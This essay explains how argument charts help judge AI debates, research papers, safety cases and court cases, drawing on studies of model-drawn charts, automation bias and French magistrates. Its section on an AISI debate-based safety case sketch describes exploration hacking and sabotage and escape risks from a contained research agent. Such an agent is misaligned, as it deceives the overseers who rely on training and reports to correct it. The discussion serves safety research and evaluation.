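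None of these tests used transcripts of AI debates. Most of the models were small or dated from 2024 and 2025, so the best current ones would probably score higher. Still, the results suggest treating a machine's list of claims as a useful draft and the lines it draws between them as suggestions.

### Testing whether a summary is faithful

A judge may get a summary as well as a chart, or instead of the transcript. A summary can leave out most of one side's case even if every sentence in it is accurate. Cunningham and colleagues test for this by charting both the debate and the summary, then comparing the two charts.

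The chart of the debate and the chart of its summary both have the numbered provisions of the parliamentary resolution at the top, so they can be compared provision by provision. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labels which statements support or attack each provision, and which support or attack other statements. A formula then gives each provision a strength between 0 and 1. The strength starts at 0.5, rises if the provision's supporters are stronger overall than its attackers, and falls if they are weaker. If a provision has a strength of 0.5 in the debate and 0.9 in the summary, the summary has probably left out some of the opposition.

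The researchers compared Claude Sonnet's and Claude Haiku's summaries of two debates. Across the four summaries, between 19% and 53% of the provisions kept the net support or net opposition they had in the debate. At most 52% kept a strength within 0.1 of the original, and in one of Haiku's summaries none did. All four summaries scored nearly the same, from 0.82 to 0.84, on a standard measure of similarity in meaning.

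One provision was a request for the European Commission to continue the Better Regulation programme. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. The chart of Haiku's summary contained three statements in favour and one against, while the chart of Sonnet's contained five in favour and six against. A judge who read only Haiku's summary would have thought almost everybody agreed.

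The scores need careful reading. Sonnet's summary fails on balance for this provision because 0.47 and 0.54 are on opposite sides of 0.5, although the difference is small. The formula also pulls provisions with many arguments on both sides towards 0.5. When every statement starts with a strength of 0.2, as in the main test, 40 simple arguments in favour and 20 against give a provision a strength of 0.51, while 4 in favour and 2 against give 0.62. A summary that kept the exact proportions could therefore still seem to exaggerate the support.

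The charts also contain doubtful links. In the chart of Haiku's summary, the only attack on Better Regulation is a complaint that the report might worsen social inequality by supporting large companies. That is a criticism of the report, but it isn't clearly a reason to stop the programme. Haiku had been right on only 68% of the labelled pairs of arguments.

The method is more useful for finding passages to reread than for passing or failing a summary. In an AI debate, the judge could put the ultimate proposition and the main supporting propositions at the top of both charts. If a proposition looks much stronger in the summary than in the transcript, the judge can list the transcript's objections to it and check which ones the summary omits.

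### Checking a chart before relying on it

An ordinary computer program can do some of the checking exactly. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) recommends starting with one. The program looks for missing labels, duplicate numbers, lines to entries that don't exist and claims that support themselves in a circle. It also checks that the text of every statement occurs in the source. Only charts that pass go to a language model for review, and a person decides any remaining questions.

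The researchers compared the program with Gemini 3.7 Flash, a language model, on charts of 112 short texts. They used the correct charts and copies with one fault added to each. The model found 96% to 100% of each kind of fault in at least one of three attempts. But it reported faults in 11 of the 112 correct charts, and on 6.2% of them its answer changed between identical requests. The program made no such mistakes and took about a thousandth of a second. The charts had at most ten entries, so the model might do worse on a long debate.

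A chart can pass all these tests and still mislead, because the program can't judge what a sentence means. The ice debate shows what a judge should look for:

| Fault | How it could look in the ice debate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted objection | Proposition 12 is missing, so nobody seems to have challenged Bob's step from 8 to 9 | Pick passages from the transcript and look for them on the chart |
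| Invented link | A line shows Alice's concession supporting 9 | Pick lines from the chart and read the passages at both ends |
| Loaded wording | An entry reads "Alice admits that the displacement increases" | Compare the entry with the original sentence and let both debaters contest it |
| False look of balance | Bob has as many boxes as Alice, although she accepts several of them | Cross out what both sides accept and group the rest by source |

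A judge who traces entries from the chart back to the transcript can find inventions and distortions but not omissions, because an omitted objection has no entry to trace. To find omissions, the judge has to work from the transcript to the chart.

A judge can keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of links. Suppose a chart has 200 links and 10 of them, or 5%, are wrong. The chance that the first link checked is correct is 190 out of 200. If it is, the chance for the next is 189 out of 199, and so on. Multiplying these chances for 20 links gives about a 34% chance that all 20 are correct, so the judge has about a 66% chance of finding at least one wrong link. Checking 50 links raises that to about 95%. *Argument Collapse* (2026), which compares arguments in essays by people and language models, used a similar check on 50 randomly chosen extractions.

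Checking a random sample of links helps the judge estimate how accurate the whole chart is, but shows little about any particular link. If one wrong link decides the debate, a random sample of 20 links out of 200 has only a 10% chance of including it. The judge should therefore check every link between the deciding claim and the ultimate proposition, and use random checks for the rest.

The debaters can help find omissions. Only one debater can win, so an omission that affects the verdict will hurt one of them, who then has a reason to report it. Asking them to argue about every line would waste time and might make the chart worse. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) had models debate whether pairs of statements in student essays were linked. Debating only the uncertain cases gave the best results of any method that needed no training, but debating every case gave worse results than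 one of the simpler methods.

A judge can also compare charts from different models. In *A Hybrid Human-AI Approach for Argument Map Creation From Transcripts* (2024), Anastasiou and De Liddo proposed that a model draft the chart and a person approve, edit or move each entry. They gave the same European Parliament transcript to three models, and the results differed considerably. Gemini Advanced left out every counter-argument although the instructions asked for them, which a second chart would have made obvious. Pirozelli and colleagues found that even a single model can produce quite different charts on different runs.

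A judge can use disagreements between charts to decide which parts of the debate to check. Agreement is weaker evidence that the charts are right, and particularly that nothing is missing, because different models tend to leave out the same replies when those are far from the arguments they answer.

Counting boxes can also mislead readers about how well supported a claim is. In an example from Vink and colleagues, a researcher charts six papers on a redesigned cancer drug and finds sixteen items supporting the claim that it helps patients and four against. But twelve of the supporting items come from studies in mice. A large trial in patients found no benefit from adding the drug to an existing treatment. Tumours responded in 27.7% of patients who took both and 36.0% of those who took only the existing treatment. Colouring the boxes by source shows how much of the support comes from mice.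 The case depends on the assumption that results in mice carry over to people, which none of the papers states.

The model that draws the chart might favour one side, and a debater might write in a way that misleads the model. It is therefore safer to use a model that takes no part in the debate, and to keep the original transcript as the final authority.

### Relying too much on the machine

Checks help only if people use them to look for mistakes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants said how confident they were, read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking its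 answer.

The suggestions didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so people would have done about as well by accepting all its answers without research. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right.

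Many participants who found no evidence against an answer took that as confirmation. One who had found nothing against a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." GPT-4's suggestions may have made this worse by directing people's attention. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

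The experiment used an older model and didn't involve charts or debates, so we can't infer from it how often a judge would accept a bad chart. But a chart drawn by a language model could have a similar effect, because it also directs people's attention. A judge who asks "Is this line reasonable?" will often find a reason to say yes. It is probably better to ask "Which objection in the transcript is missing from the chart?" and to write down a provisional answer to the debate before seeing the chart.

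Other studies of how well people work with AI systems have had mixed results. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. They did worse at making decisions but better at creating content. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. AISI lists as an open question whether people who rate AI systems' work tend to ignore AI assistance or follow it uncritically.

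Judges who don't draw the chart themselves may also understand the debate less well. Vink and colleagues showed GroundWork to four professionals in hour-long sessions. The professionals liked being able to question a single claim or piece of evidence, but a consultant worried about handing over the work of organising documents: "It is also my way of learning to understand those documents." A lawyer wanted freedom to try out different arrangements. Four people's reactions to a demonstration can't show that a machine-drawn chart harms understanding, but the concern is reasonable. For example, the judge in the ice debate notices the two meanings of "displacement" by trying and failing to write the sentence as a single proposition.

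The professionals also considered things that the lines on a chart don't show. The lawyer gave more weight to higher courts and recent cases, and an immunologist gave less to papers that hadn't been peer-reviewed. A model could list such facts about each source, but deciding how much they matter is part of judging.

For most long debates, it seems sensible for the model to number the statements, attach the passages and suggest which statements repeat each other. The judge can then draw the lines connecting the statements in the main dispute without looking at the model's version, and compare the two afterwards. This takes longer than accepting the finished chart, but the judge does the part that models do worst and that is most likely to help the judge understand the debate.

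## How to chart a research argument or safety case

The judge of an AI debate can find most of the objections in the transcript, but a research paper usually presents only one side. Its authors may list some limitations, but nobody makes them answer a critic, and they may never have thought of the most damaging objection. Much of the support is outside the text, in data, code or proofs that the reader may never open.

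Suppose an AI system writes a paper claiming that a new training method makes language models give fewer false answers. In the key list for this invented paper, the judge no longer needs the turn numbers, but does need to record where the support is and who raised each point:

| No. | Proposition | Where the support is | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The new method makes models give fewer false answers | Propositions 2 to 5 | Author |
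| 2 | A model trained the old way got 50 of 500 questions wrong, and one trained the new way got 30 of another 500 wrong | Data | Author |
| 3 | The scoring program marks answers correctly | Code | Author |
| 4 | The two models differed only in how the author trained them | Training records | Author |
| 5 | The test questions resemble the ones people will ask | None; assumption | Nobody |
| 6 | The author tried twenty methods and reported only the best | Log of experiments, if there is one | Judge; possible objection |

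A judge who can't read code can still test proposition 3 by looking up twenty of the answers and comparing their own marks with the program's. Proposition 6 is harder to test because the published figures would be the same whether the author ran one test or twenty, so the judge has to ask for the log. If the method made no difference, a single test would show a gap this large in its favour by chance about 1% of the time. If the author ran twenty independent tests of useless methods, the chance that at least one would look this good is about 18%.

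An unanswered objection also means less here than in a debate, where the other side had a chance to reply. Nobody has answered 6 because nobody has asked about it, so it remains an open question until somebody reads the log. A chart with no objections may only mean that nobody looked for any. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* gives the example of a woman who looks in her garage, sees no car and concludes that there isn't one, a conclusion that is only as reliable as her search.

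So somebody has to supply the objections. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, describes how engineers at the software company BlackBerry QNX look for three kinds of doubt. The claim may be wrong, the evidence may be wrong, or both may be right but the evidence may only weakly support the claim. For the invented paper, another team might repeat the test and find no improvement, the scoring program might count refusals as correct answers, or the author might have picked the best of twenty results. A judge can ask about each kind of doubt without knowing the subject, though an expert will probably think of more possible errors.

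Another AI system could also play the missing opponent. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by researchers at AISI, includes a plan for checking research papers written by an AI system. A "checker" version of the system debates questions such as whether the paper makes false claims, and the developers use the paper only if it passes several debates in a row. Repeating the debate protects against chance errors, but a flaw that judges regularly miss could get through every time. The researchers admit that these questions might not catch a paper whose claims are true but subtly misleading.

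### Safety cases and their notations

In a safety case, developers use evidence to argue step by step that their system is safe enough for a stated use. The use is part of the claim because an AI system might be safe in an offline datacentre but dangerous with internet access. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry in the 1950s. In Britain, new systems in defence, nuclear power and rail now need a safety case before going into service. Several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases, or something like them, for future systems.

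Engineers often draw the argument as a chart. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), both of which build on Toulmin's work. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) describes the main GSN symbols, and the AISI sketch uses CAE:

| What the reader needs to know | GSN | CAE, as in the AISI sketch |
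|---|---|---|
| What has to be true | Goal (rectangle) | Claim (blue oval) |
| Why the parts below are enough | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument (green parallelogram) |
| What supports it | Evidence, or "solution" (oval) | Evidence (purple box) |
| What the argument takes as its setting | Context (rounded rectangle) | Grey elements |
| What could defeat it | No special symbol in 2015 | Defeater (red oval) |

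In an example from *Combining software evidence* (2005), the goal is that a system can tolerate the failure of any single component, and the strategy is to eliminate all hazards. The evidence for one hazard is a fault tree, a diagram of the ways that hazard could occur.

The parallelograms in a CAE chart are for explaining why the parts of a claim are enough to establish it, which Wigmore's charts leave to the reader. Whoever divides the claim must give this explanation unless the claim follows from the parts by logic. For example, the AISI researchers divide the harm an AI agent could do from inside a datacentre into false research, malicious code and escape. They add a side-claim that there are no other important ways to cause harm, and propose to support it with expert analysis of the threats. The law lists the elements of murder but not those of a safe AI system, so a judge should look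 closely at these side-claims.

GSN took longer to add a way to show objections. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021) lists additions for dialectic (argument and counter-argument) among the changes in version 3. In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, Graydon finds that people can read the context symbol, which predates these additions, in several ways, and warns that readers may become confident in a system for the wrong reasons.

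### The four claims in the AISI sketch

The sketch concerns an imagined AI agent, slightly better than people at AI research, that works inside a company. The developers send it a question, and it works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, which replaces one or two weeks of human work. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The top claim is that the agent won't cause unacceptable outcomes. Under it are four key claims:

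| Key claim | What it rests on | What a non-expert could check | Where they would have to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game | A proof that good players can exist, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that the agent isn't holding back | Whether its scores have stopped rising and its answers look reasonable | Whether it is avoiding arguments that would win |
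| 2. An agent that plays well is mostly correct | Theory about debate, and human judgments without large systematic errors | How often judges were right in trial debates with known answers | Whether the theory holds for real systems |
| 3. The agent stays mostly correct in use | Continued debate and training | Records of when the debates and retraining took place | Whether the retraining is frequent enough |
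| 4. A few errors can't cause serious harm | Limits on the agent, and an estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would need | The arithmetic, and whether the datacentre is offline | The estimate |

The biggest gap is in claim 1. An agent might deliberately avoid a strong line of argument during training so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might never use a particular counter-argument, to keep people from learning about it. Its scores would still level off, so the evidence a non-expert can check wouldn't reveal the problem. The researchers list several ideas for detecting this but say nobody yet knows how to do so reliably.

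They also say that it is "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking is the main thing that could go wrong at this point, and leave the evidence box for that claim blank. Another blank box, under claim 2, is for evidence that small changes in the debaters' probability estimates wouldn't change the result. A non-expert can see that both claims lack evidence without understanding them.

A full box can be more misleading than an empty one. Several boxes in the sketch list proofs or test results that a developer would need but nobody has produced, because the sketch is a plan for a future argument. A judge who charts a document like this should mark each piece of evidence as finished, partial or only proposed, so that a proposed experiment doesn't look the same as a completed one.

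For claim 2, the researchers can't check the agent's answers directly, so they compare them with those of an imaginary debate in which judges examine every possible argument and counter-argument. The developer would have to show that real debate gives nearly the same answers as this exhaustive debate, and that the exhaustive debate would usually be right.

Non-experts can contribute most to the part about human judgment. The developer could run trial debates in mathematics, where the right answers are known, and count the judges' mistakes. But judges who do well there may do worse on questions that nobody can verify. Training would also use a model that imitates human judges, so the developer must show both that the people judge well and that the model copies them accurately.

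One defeater under claim 2 is the trick with "displacement" from the ice debate. A judge who sees only one part of the argument wouldn't notice it, and the researchers say the form of debate they have in mind doesn't prevent this. The sketch itself uses "honesty" in an unusual sense, to mean giving correct answers. By that definition, an agent that makes an innocent mistake isn't honest, and one that misleads people with true statements might be.

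Claim 4 contains a calculation that a non-expert can follow. The sketch gives no figures, but suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, at most 1% of them are bad, and sabotage would need 30 bad actions. The agent can take at most ten bad actions, so it can't succeed. But if the 1% is an average over many runs, the agent could take 30 bad actions in one run and none in the next two. The judge should ask whether the limit applies to every run. Experts would supply the figure of 30, and the researchers warn that the agent might learn to do the same damage with fewer actions as training continues. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't continue a plan from one run to the next, which is why the developers reset the datacentre.

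The researchers conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The chart helps a reader see why, because the problems are concentrated in a few places. It doesn't help much in deciding whether a proposed repair works.

### What safety engineers know about their charts

Safety engineers developed these notations in the 1990s, but apparently no published controlled trial has tested whether they help reviewers find flaws. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, call the evidence for their value "poor". Much of it comes from interviews with people who use safety cases and from accounts of successful projects.

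The nearest experiments are about security risks. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi tested how well 61 professionals understood risk assessments presented as tables and diagrams. Tables were the easiest to understand, and text labels improved the diagrams. A drawing therefore isn't necessarily clearer than a list, though understanding what an assessment contains is different from noticing what is missing from an argument.

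Readers also have to learn a chart's symbols before they can follow it. In *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, Heavner and Holloway (2017) offer structured prose as an alternative for assessors who know little about the system, and a table for those who know more. They draw on research into how people learn from texts but don't test either format. They advise writers to state each assumption only once, because repetition can make an argument seem stronger than it is.

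Mistakes seem to be common in safety cases. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three safety cases from industry. Graydon reports counts from this work that add up to 45 fallacies, including 16 uses of the wrong reasons for a claim, 10 misuses of language and 5 omissions of key evidence. Two reviewers each missed some fallacies that the other found.

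The most serious criticism is that a safety case encourages confirmation bias. The people writing it set out to show that the system is safe, so they look for evidence that it is. Critics often cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said that it missed the key dangers. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases in general encourage this bias. She has also suggested that regulators end up sharing the outlook of the people presenting the evidence.

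Other engineers disagree. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes*, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't show the same bias if it is such a big problem. In another thread on that list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor saw no difference in how assessors work when there is a safety case, and knew of companies that present the same arguments under both systems. These personal impressions suggest that safety cases may be no worse than other ways of presenting evidence, but not that any method is free of bias. Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but consider confirmation bias a credible risk.

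The choice of notation may matter. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reported an experiment on whether notation influences an argument's structure. Hobbs later cited this paper as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias.

His company, BlackBerry QNX, had prepared six safety cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, and all of them had satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 case, it kept GSN but asked engineers to argue that the system was unsafe, and then tried to eliminate each of their arguments. This exposed more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. One concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submit new code for review. Programmers had always said they followed the rule, but when asked if they could think of a time when they hadn't, some said that people didn't always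 publish new results after revising the code.

This is a company's account of its own work, without a comparison group, and a seventh careful look might have found some of the problems anyway. But the problems were real, and changing the question takes very little effort. A judge of a research paper could likewise ask the author "Which results did you leave out?" instead of "Did you report everything?"

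Writing safety cases too late may be a bigger problem for AI than for older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases about AI alignment for justifying systems that have already been developed, instead of guiding how hazards are managed throughout a system's life. The debate-based sketch is a partial exception, because it concerns a system that doesn't exist yet. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) describes how his team at AISI uses such arguments to divide the research into smaller problems. This use gives researchers a reason to look for gaps in a safety case, which a company about to release a product would rather not find.

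### When a computer has checked the proof

Some research arguments contain a proof written in a formal language, so a computer can check every step. If the checker works properly and accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the premises. A judge who only wants to know whether the reasoning is valid then doesn't need a chart of the steps, and the chart would probably be unreadable. Graydon describes a project that turned formal proofs into GSN charts automatically. The project's researchers found direct conversion "far from satisfactory" because the proofs contained too many details.

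The judge can put the whole proof in one box and focus on whether the formal statement is the one that matters. Suppose a company has a checked proof that its program always produces a list in alphabetical order. A program that always produces an empty list would also satisfy that statement, so the statement should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input. A judge who can't read the proof can still find this gap by having someone translate the statement into ordinary language, then asking what useless program would satisfy it.

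Words can also change meaning when an argument is translated into the formal language. In Graydon's example, a computer takes the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and correctly derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. Rushby (2016), in *Marktoberdorf NATO Summer School 2016, Lecture 2*, lists other possible faults, such as a formal model that covers only part of the problem or makes wrong assumptions about the system's surroundings. Graydon points out that none of the seven kinds of fallacy in the three industrial safety cases was strictly an error of logical form, so a proof checker might not have caught any of them.

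The first key claim of the AISI sketch would need a proof that debaters can play the game well without too much computing power, meaning that one debater needs at most a polynomial factor more than the other. For a problem of size 10, that factor could be 10², which is 100, or 10²⁰, which no computer could manage. Both satisfy the requirement, so a correct proof could still have no practical use. The proof would also show only that such debaters exist. The sketch treats it as a separate claim that training would produce them.

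The chart should therefore have a box for the proof, with separate entries for what the proved statement means and for each assumption. The judge also needs to see how the rest of the argument uses the proof. Graydon mentions software timings that engineers measured on the false assumption that nothing ever interrupts a task. Even if the measurements are accurate and a proof that uses them is valid, they don't show that the program will finish on time when something interrupts a task.

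## What happened when lawyers and court judges used charts

Lawyers have had more than a century to try Wigmore's charts, but have mostly used them to teach students and study finished cases. Few court judges seem to have drawn one, and the most detailed account of court judges trying comes from France.

### The teaching record

Wigmore taught his method in a class called "Evidence I" and built a textbook around it, which went through three editions between 1913 and 1937, but hardly anyone else adopted the method. The legal scholar William Twining, whom Goodwin quotes, later called the book a "lead balloon" with almost no visible effect on American legal thought or teaching. Leclerc and colleagues say there is no sign that court judges, for whom Wigmore intended the method, ever relied on it in their work. Goodwin mentions one possible exception, American intelligence agencies, where an oral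 tradition is said to have preserved the method.

The revival began in the late 1960s, when Schum came across Wigmore's book in a library basement. He later recommended it to decision theorists and AI researchers, while Anderson and Twining wrote a textbook for law students. A later edition, Anderson, Schum and Twining's *Analysis of Evidence* (2005), is meant to be more "user friendly" and lets teachers use only the parts they want.

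*A Proof-oriented Model of Evidence Teaching* (Palmer, 2002) describes in detail a course that Palmer taught using the method at the University of Melbourne. Law students spent the first three of their twelve weekly three-hour classes on facts, before they learned any rules about what a court may hear. They worked on an invented murder file, first putting the events in order and then tracing how each item bore on the case. In the third class they learned to organise all the evidence as a story, an outline or a chart. The story came most easily to them. Palmer found Wigmore's own charts "forbidding to look at" and almost impossible to decipher, so the students used software that puts words in the boxes.

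Palmer's students told him that the work on facts had improved their thinking and arguing in general. He also reports a survey about a new form of assessment, in which students analysed a realistic case file instead of sitting an exam. In the survey, 89% of students agreed, at least to some extent, that this tested them better than a traditional exam question. The survey wasn't about charts. Palmer's instructions let students attach an outline instead of a chart, so good work on the file wouldn't show that charting had helped.

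Tillers worried more that drawing charts would bore students. In 2011 his course on investigating facts had just grown to two semesters, which gave him time to take chains of inference seriously, but he still wondered how far he should force students through the "painstaking process" of drawing them. He thought it was critical to give them software that made the work less tedious.

Connolly (2009), in *Fact management and decision-making skills*, adapted the chart for business students, who often struggle with legal problems in their assessments. He argued that a simplified chart could teach the skills that both these problems and ordinary business decisions require, such as picking out the issues and organising the facts. His stated aim was to explain and adapt the method, not to test it.

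None of these teachers reports comparing students who drew charts with similar students who wrote outlines, or checking whether the charts led to more accurate conclusions. None reports how many students kept drawing charts after the course. Their praise is weak evidence, both because of these gaps and because they had chosen to teach the method. Their complaints about tedium deserve more weight because they wanted the method to succeed.

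### Fifteen French magistrates

Leclerc, Vergès and Vial worked with France's national school for magistrates from 2018 to 2020. They obtained two complete case files, as a court judge would see them before a trial, and changed people's names. Earlier studies had mostly reconstructed the evidence from published judgments.

In the Lambert case, somebody stabbed a man several times late one evening. The victim said his attacker was Lambert, who lived a few floors below, but nobody else had seen the attacker. The victim had taken drugs, Lambert was very drunk, and there was no known motive. When the police called at 1 a.m., Lambert had apparently just mopped his floor, but a test for cleaned-up blood was negative. A criminal court convicted Lambert, but an appeal court acquitted him.

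In the Caro case, a watch worth €30,000 disappeared from a hotel room. A camera had recorded the chambermaid, Caro, going into the room during the day for no obvious reason. She had looked at pictures of the same model on her phone, which contained almost no text messages. The police never found the watch.

Fifteen working magistrates from the Lyon and Grenoble appeal courts took part. Each received the Lambert file before the first session, in September 2019, and decided whether the defendant was guilty. Two thirds thought he was. The researchers then used the case to teach their simplified chart, which they adjusted after hearing the magistrates' comments. In November the same magistrates applied the adjusted chart to the Caro file, discussed it and filled in a questionnaire.

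The chart has three levels below the question of guilt. This is one branch from the Lambert case:

| Level | Entries |
|---|---|
| Decisive fact | The defendant had no weapons |
| Relevant facts | He doesn't generally carry a weapon; the police found none where he sleeps |
| Evidence | Statements by the defendant and by the cousin he was staying with; the police record of a visit to the home |

The decisive facts serve the same purpose as the main supporting propositions on a Wigmore chart. The researchers renamed them because court judges didn't understand terms such as "penultimate" and "probandum". They recommend using five to ten decisive facts, because a court judge who uses fewer may leave out part of the case, and one who uses more may still get lost in it. The person drawing the chart works down from the decisive facts to the evidence, then back up, marking how convincing each item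 is. They then decide the case from the decisive facts alone, but not simply by counting how many favour each side.

### What the magistrates gained

Without charts, the court judges tended to list the evidence for the prosecution and the defence separately. To draw a chart, they had to work out which items supported or contradicted each other. The best example is from the Caro case. The maid said she had gone back into the room to close a window, which the investigators thought would take about 25 seconds. In a summary of the camera recordings, her time inside was given as two minutes. But the file also contained a detailed log of the same recordings, which showed she was there for only 18 seconds and made her explanation plausible.

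Leclerc and colleagues credit the chart with helping to establish that the log was better evidence than the summary. A careful reader of both documents could have noticed the conflict without a chart, and the study can't show how often people miss it without one. But a chart could make the conflict easier to notice, because it lists both documents under the same fact and so puts their times side by side, even if the documents are far apart in the file.

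The chart also exposed guesses in the police reasoning about Caro's phone. The police found very few messages on it and concluded that she had deleted the rest, and then that she had done so to hide her guilt. The first conclusion depends on the generalisation that a 19-year-old sends a lot of messages, and the second depends on a generalisation about why suspects delete things. A reader of the police report might take all of this as one finding, but the chart shows that only the small number of messages comes directly from the evidence.

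The third benefit was in writing judgments. A court judge can use the numbered list and the chart as a plan for the written reasons. Leclerc and colleagues found this especially helpful for acquittals, which are hard to explain when the reason is that there isn't enough evidence. In the Caro case, the chart shows direct evidence that the maid entered the room but none that she took the watch, so a court judge who acquitted her could point to that gap.

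The study had no control group and no measure of accuracy. Nobody knows for certain whether Lambert or Caro was guilty, and the appeal court's acquittal of Lambert means only that it had a reasonable doubt. The researchers were teaching and assessing their own method, and they don't report whether any magistrates changed their verdicts after charting. Their observations are good evidence about whether court judges can use a chart and what judges dislike about it, but they don't show that charts lead to better verdicts.

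### Missing evidence and disputed wording

The magistrates' complaints do not depend on a control group in the same way, because anyone can check several of them on the charts. For example, the police never found the knife used in the Lambert stabbing, which weakened the prosecution's case. The chart had no place for this, because every fact on it has to come from a piece of evidence in the file. It could include the police's failure to find a weapon where Lambert slept, which was in a police record, but not the more general point that the prosecution had no weapon to show.

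A neighbour had also seen somebody leave the building and get into a green car. The police didn't follow this up. The chart could show that another person might have been the attacker, but it couldn't show that the investigation was incomplete, which mattered to some of the magistrates and to the appeal court.

Someone making a chart could add an entry such as "the police did not look for the driver of the green car" and mark it as a gap. The judge of an AI debate could do the same for evidence that neither debater has produced. But somebody has to notice the gap first, and a method that starts by listing what is in the file does little to help them notice it.

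The other complaints were about the decisive facts. The researchers had drawn the Lambert chart themselves, with six decisive facts for the prosecution and three for the defence. They marked two of the defence's facts as doubtful, which left only the lack of a motive. A quick reader would find the case against Lambert overwhelming. Yet a third of the magistrates would have acquitted him, and some accused the researchers of choosing facts that favoured the prosecution.

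One of the six was that a weapon had injured the victim. The evidence for this was so strong that nobody disputed it, and several magistrates thought it didn't belong on the chart. The dispute was over whether Lambert had been in the victim's flat, and on that there was only the victim's word against his. The researchers wrote that he "may have been present at the time of the act". This let them include his phone's location, which put him in the area. One magistrate objected that "either he was present or he was not", but if the researchers had written that he was present, nobody would have known whether that was true.

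The weaker wording is true, but it proves very little. Lambert lived in the building, so his phone would probably have been in the area whether or not he attacked anybody, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. On the chart, it still supports a decisive fact for the prosecution. A debater who replaces a claim they can't prove with a similar one they can prove would gain the same advantage, and the judge might see only that the new claim has plenty of support.

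Leclerc and colleagues conclude that choosing and wording the decisive facts is unavoidably subjective, and that a chart hardly makes this part of the reasoning more objective. They also expect these choices to make it difficult for several court judges on a panel to compare their views through charts. This problem is more serious than tedium because software won't remove it. But in the disagreement over "may have been present", the chart helped the magistrates point to the exact words they objected to, which is harder to do with a general impression that a case looks strong.

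### Charts and tables in real cases

The published Wigmore charts of famous trials were drawn after the verdicts. Wigmore worked from finished cases, and later scholars did the same when they charted the trial of Sacco and Vanzetti, a New Zealand murder case and a prosecution over the genocide in Rwanda. Such charts can help people study a decision, but the analyst already knows how the case ended and often which facts the court thought important.

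Courts have more experience with tables of evidence, which lack the chains of inference on a Wigmore chart but raise the same question of who does the work. In February 2015, a judge at the International Criminal Court ordered both sides in the case of Dominic Ongwen, accused of war crimes in Uganda, to submit "in-depth analysis charts" listing each piece of evidence under the part of the alleged crime it concerned. The judge wanted to help the defence understand why the prosecution relied on each item.

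Neither side wanted the charts. The prosecutor said she couldn't finish hers before the hearing planned for January 2016 without extra staff or reassigning people from other work. The defence estimated from an earlier case that the result could exceed 26,000 pages, which would take one person two working years to read at 50 pages a day. Both sides were arguing against the order, so they had reason to exaggerate. In *The Prosecutor v. Dominic Ongwen* (International Criminal Court, 2015), the appeal judges reversed the order because the judge hadn't first asked the parties whether the charts would be useful or practical. They warned of a possible "disproportionate burden" and delay, but didn't decide whether the charts would have helped. The court's *Chambers Practice Manual* (International Criminal Court, 2024) goes further and says that nobody can impose such a chart on either party.

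English family courts have had a different problem with Scott Schedules, which are tables that list allegations separately. 7BR's *Re H and other case digest* (2021) reports that the parties in a 2021 appeal about domestic abuse agreed almost unanimously that these tables had become a "potential barrier to fairness and good process". One worry was that a court going through separate incidents could miss a pattern of controlling behaviour. Even a short table that took little work could hide such a pattern. The appeal court agreed that it was time to move away from the tables, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *H-N and Others (children) summary* (2022).

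### What charting costs in hours

Nobody seems to have published how long it takes to draw a Wigmore chart, so any estimate has to start from related work. The best documented case is a map of the dispute over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. The Society Library, a non-profit that maps public debates, made it by hand, and its founder describes the project in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* (Joyce). The map has 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 sources. It took about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. The team stopped when its grant ran out, before finishing the map.

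That comes to about 82 minutes for each entry. The figure includes research in government archives, news reports and even activists' videos, so it is far too high for a judge who already has a transcript. As a rough alternative, suppose that a practised person needs five minutes to word an entry, find its place and check it:

| Chart | Entries | At five minutes each | At the Diablo Canyon rate |
|---|---|---|---|
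| The invented ice debate | 12 | 1 hour | 16 hours |
| A simple French criminal case | 100 | 8 hours | 136 hours |
| A fairly full analysis of a decided case | 300 | 25 hours | 409 hours |
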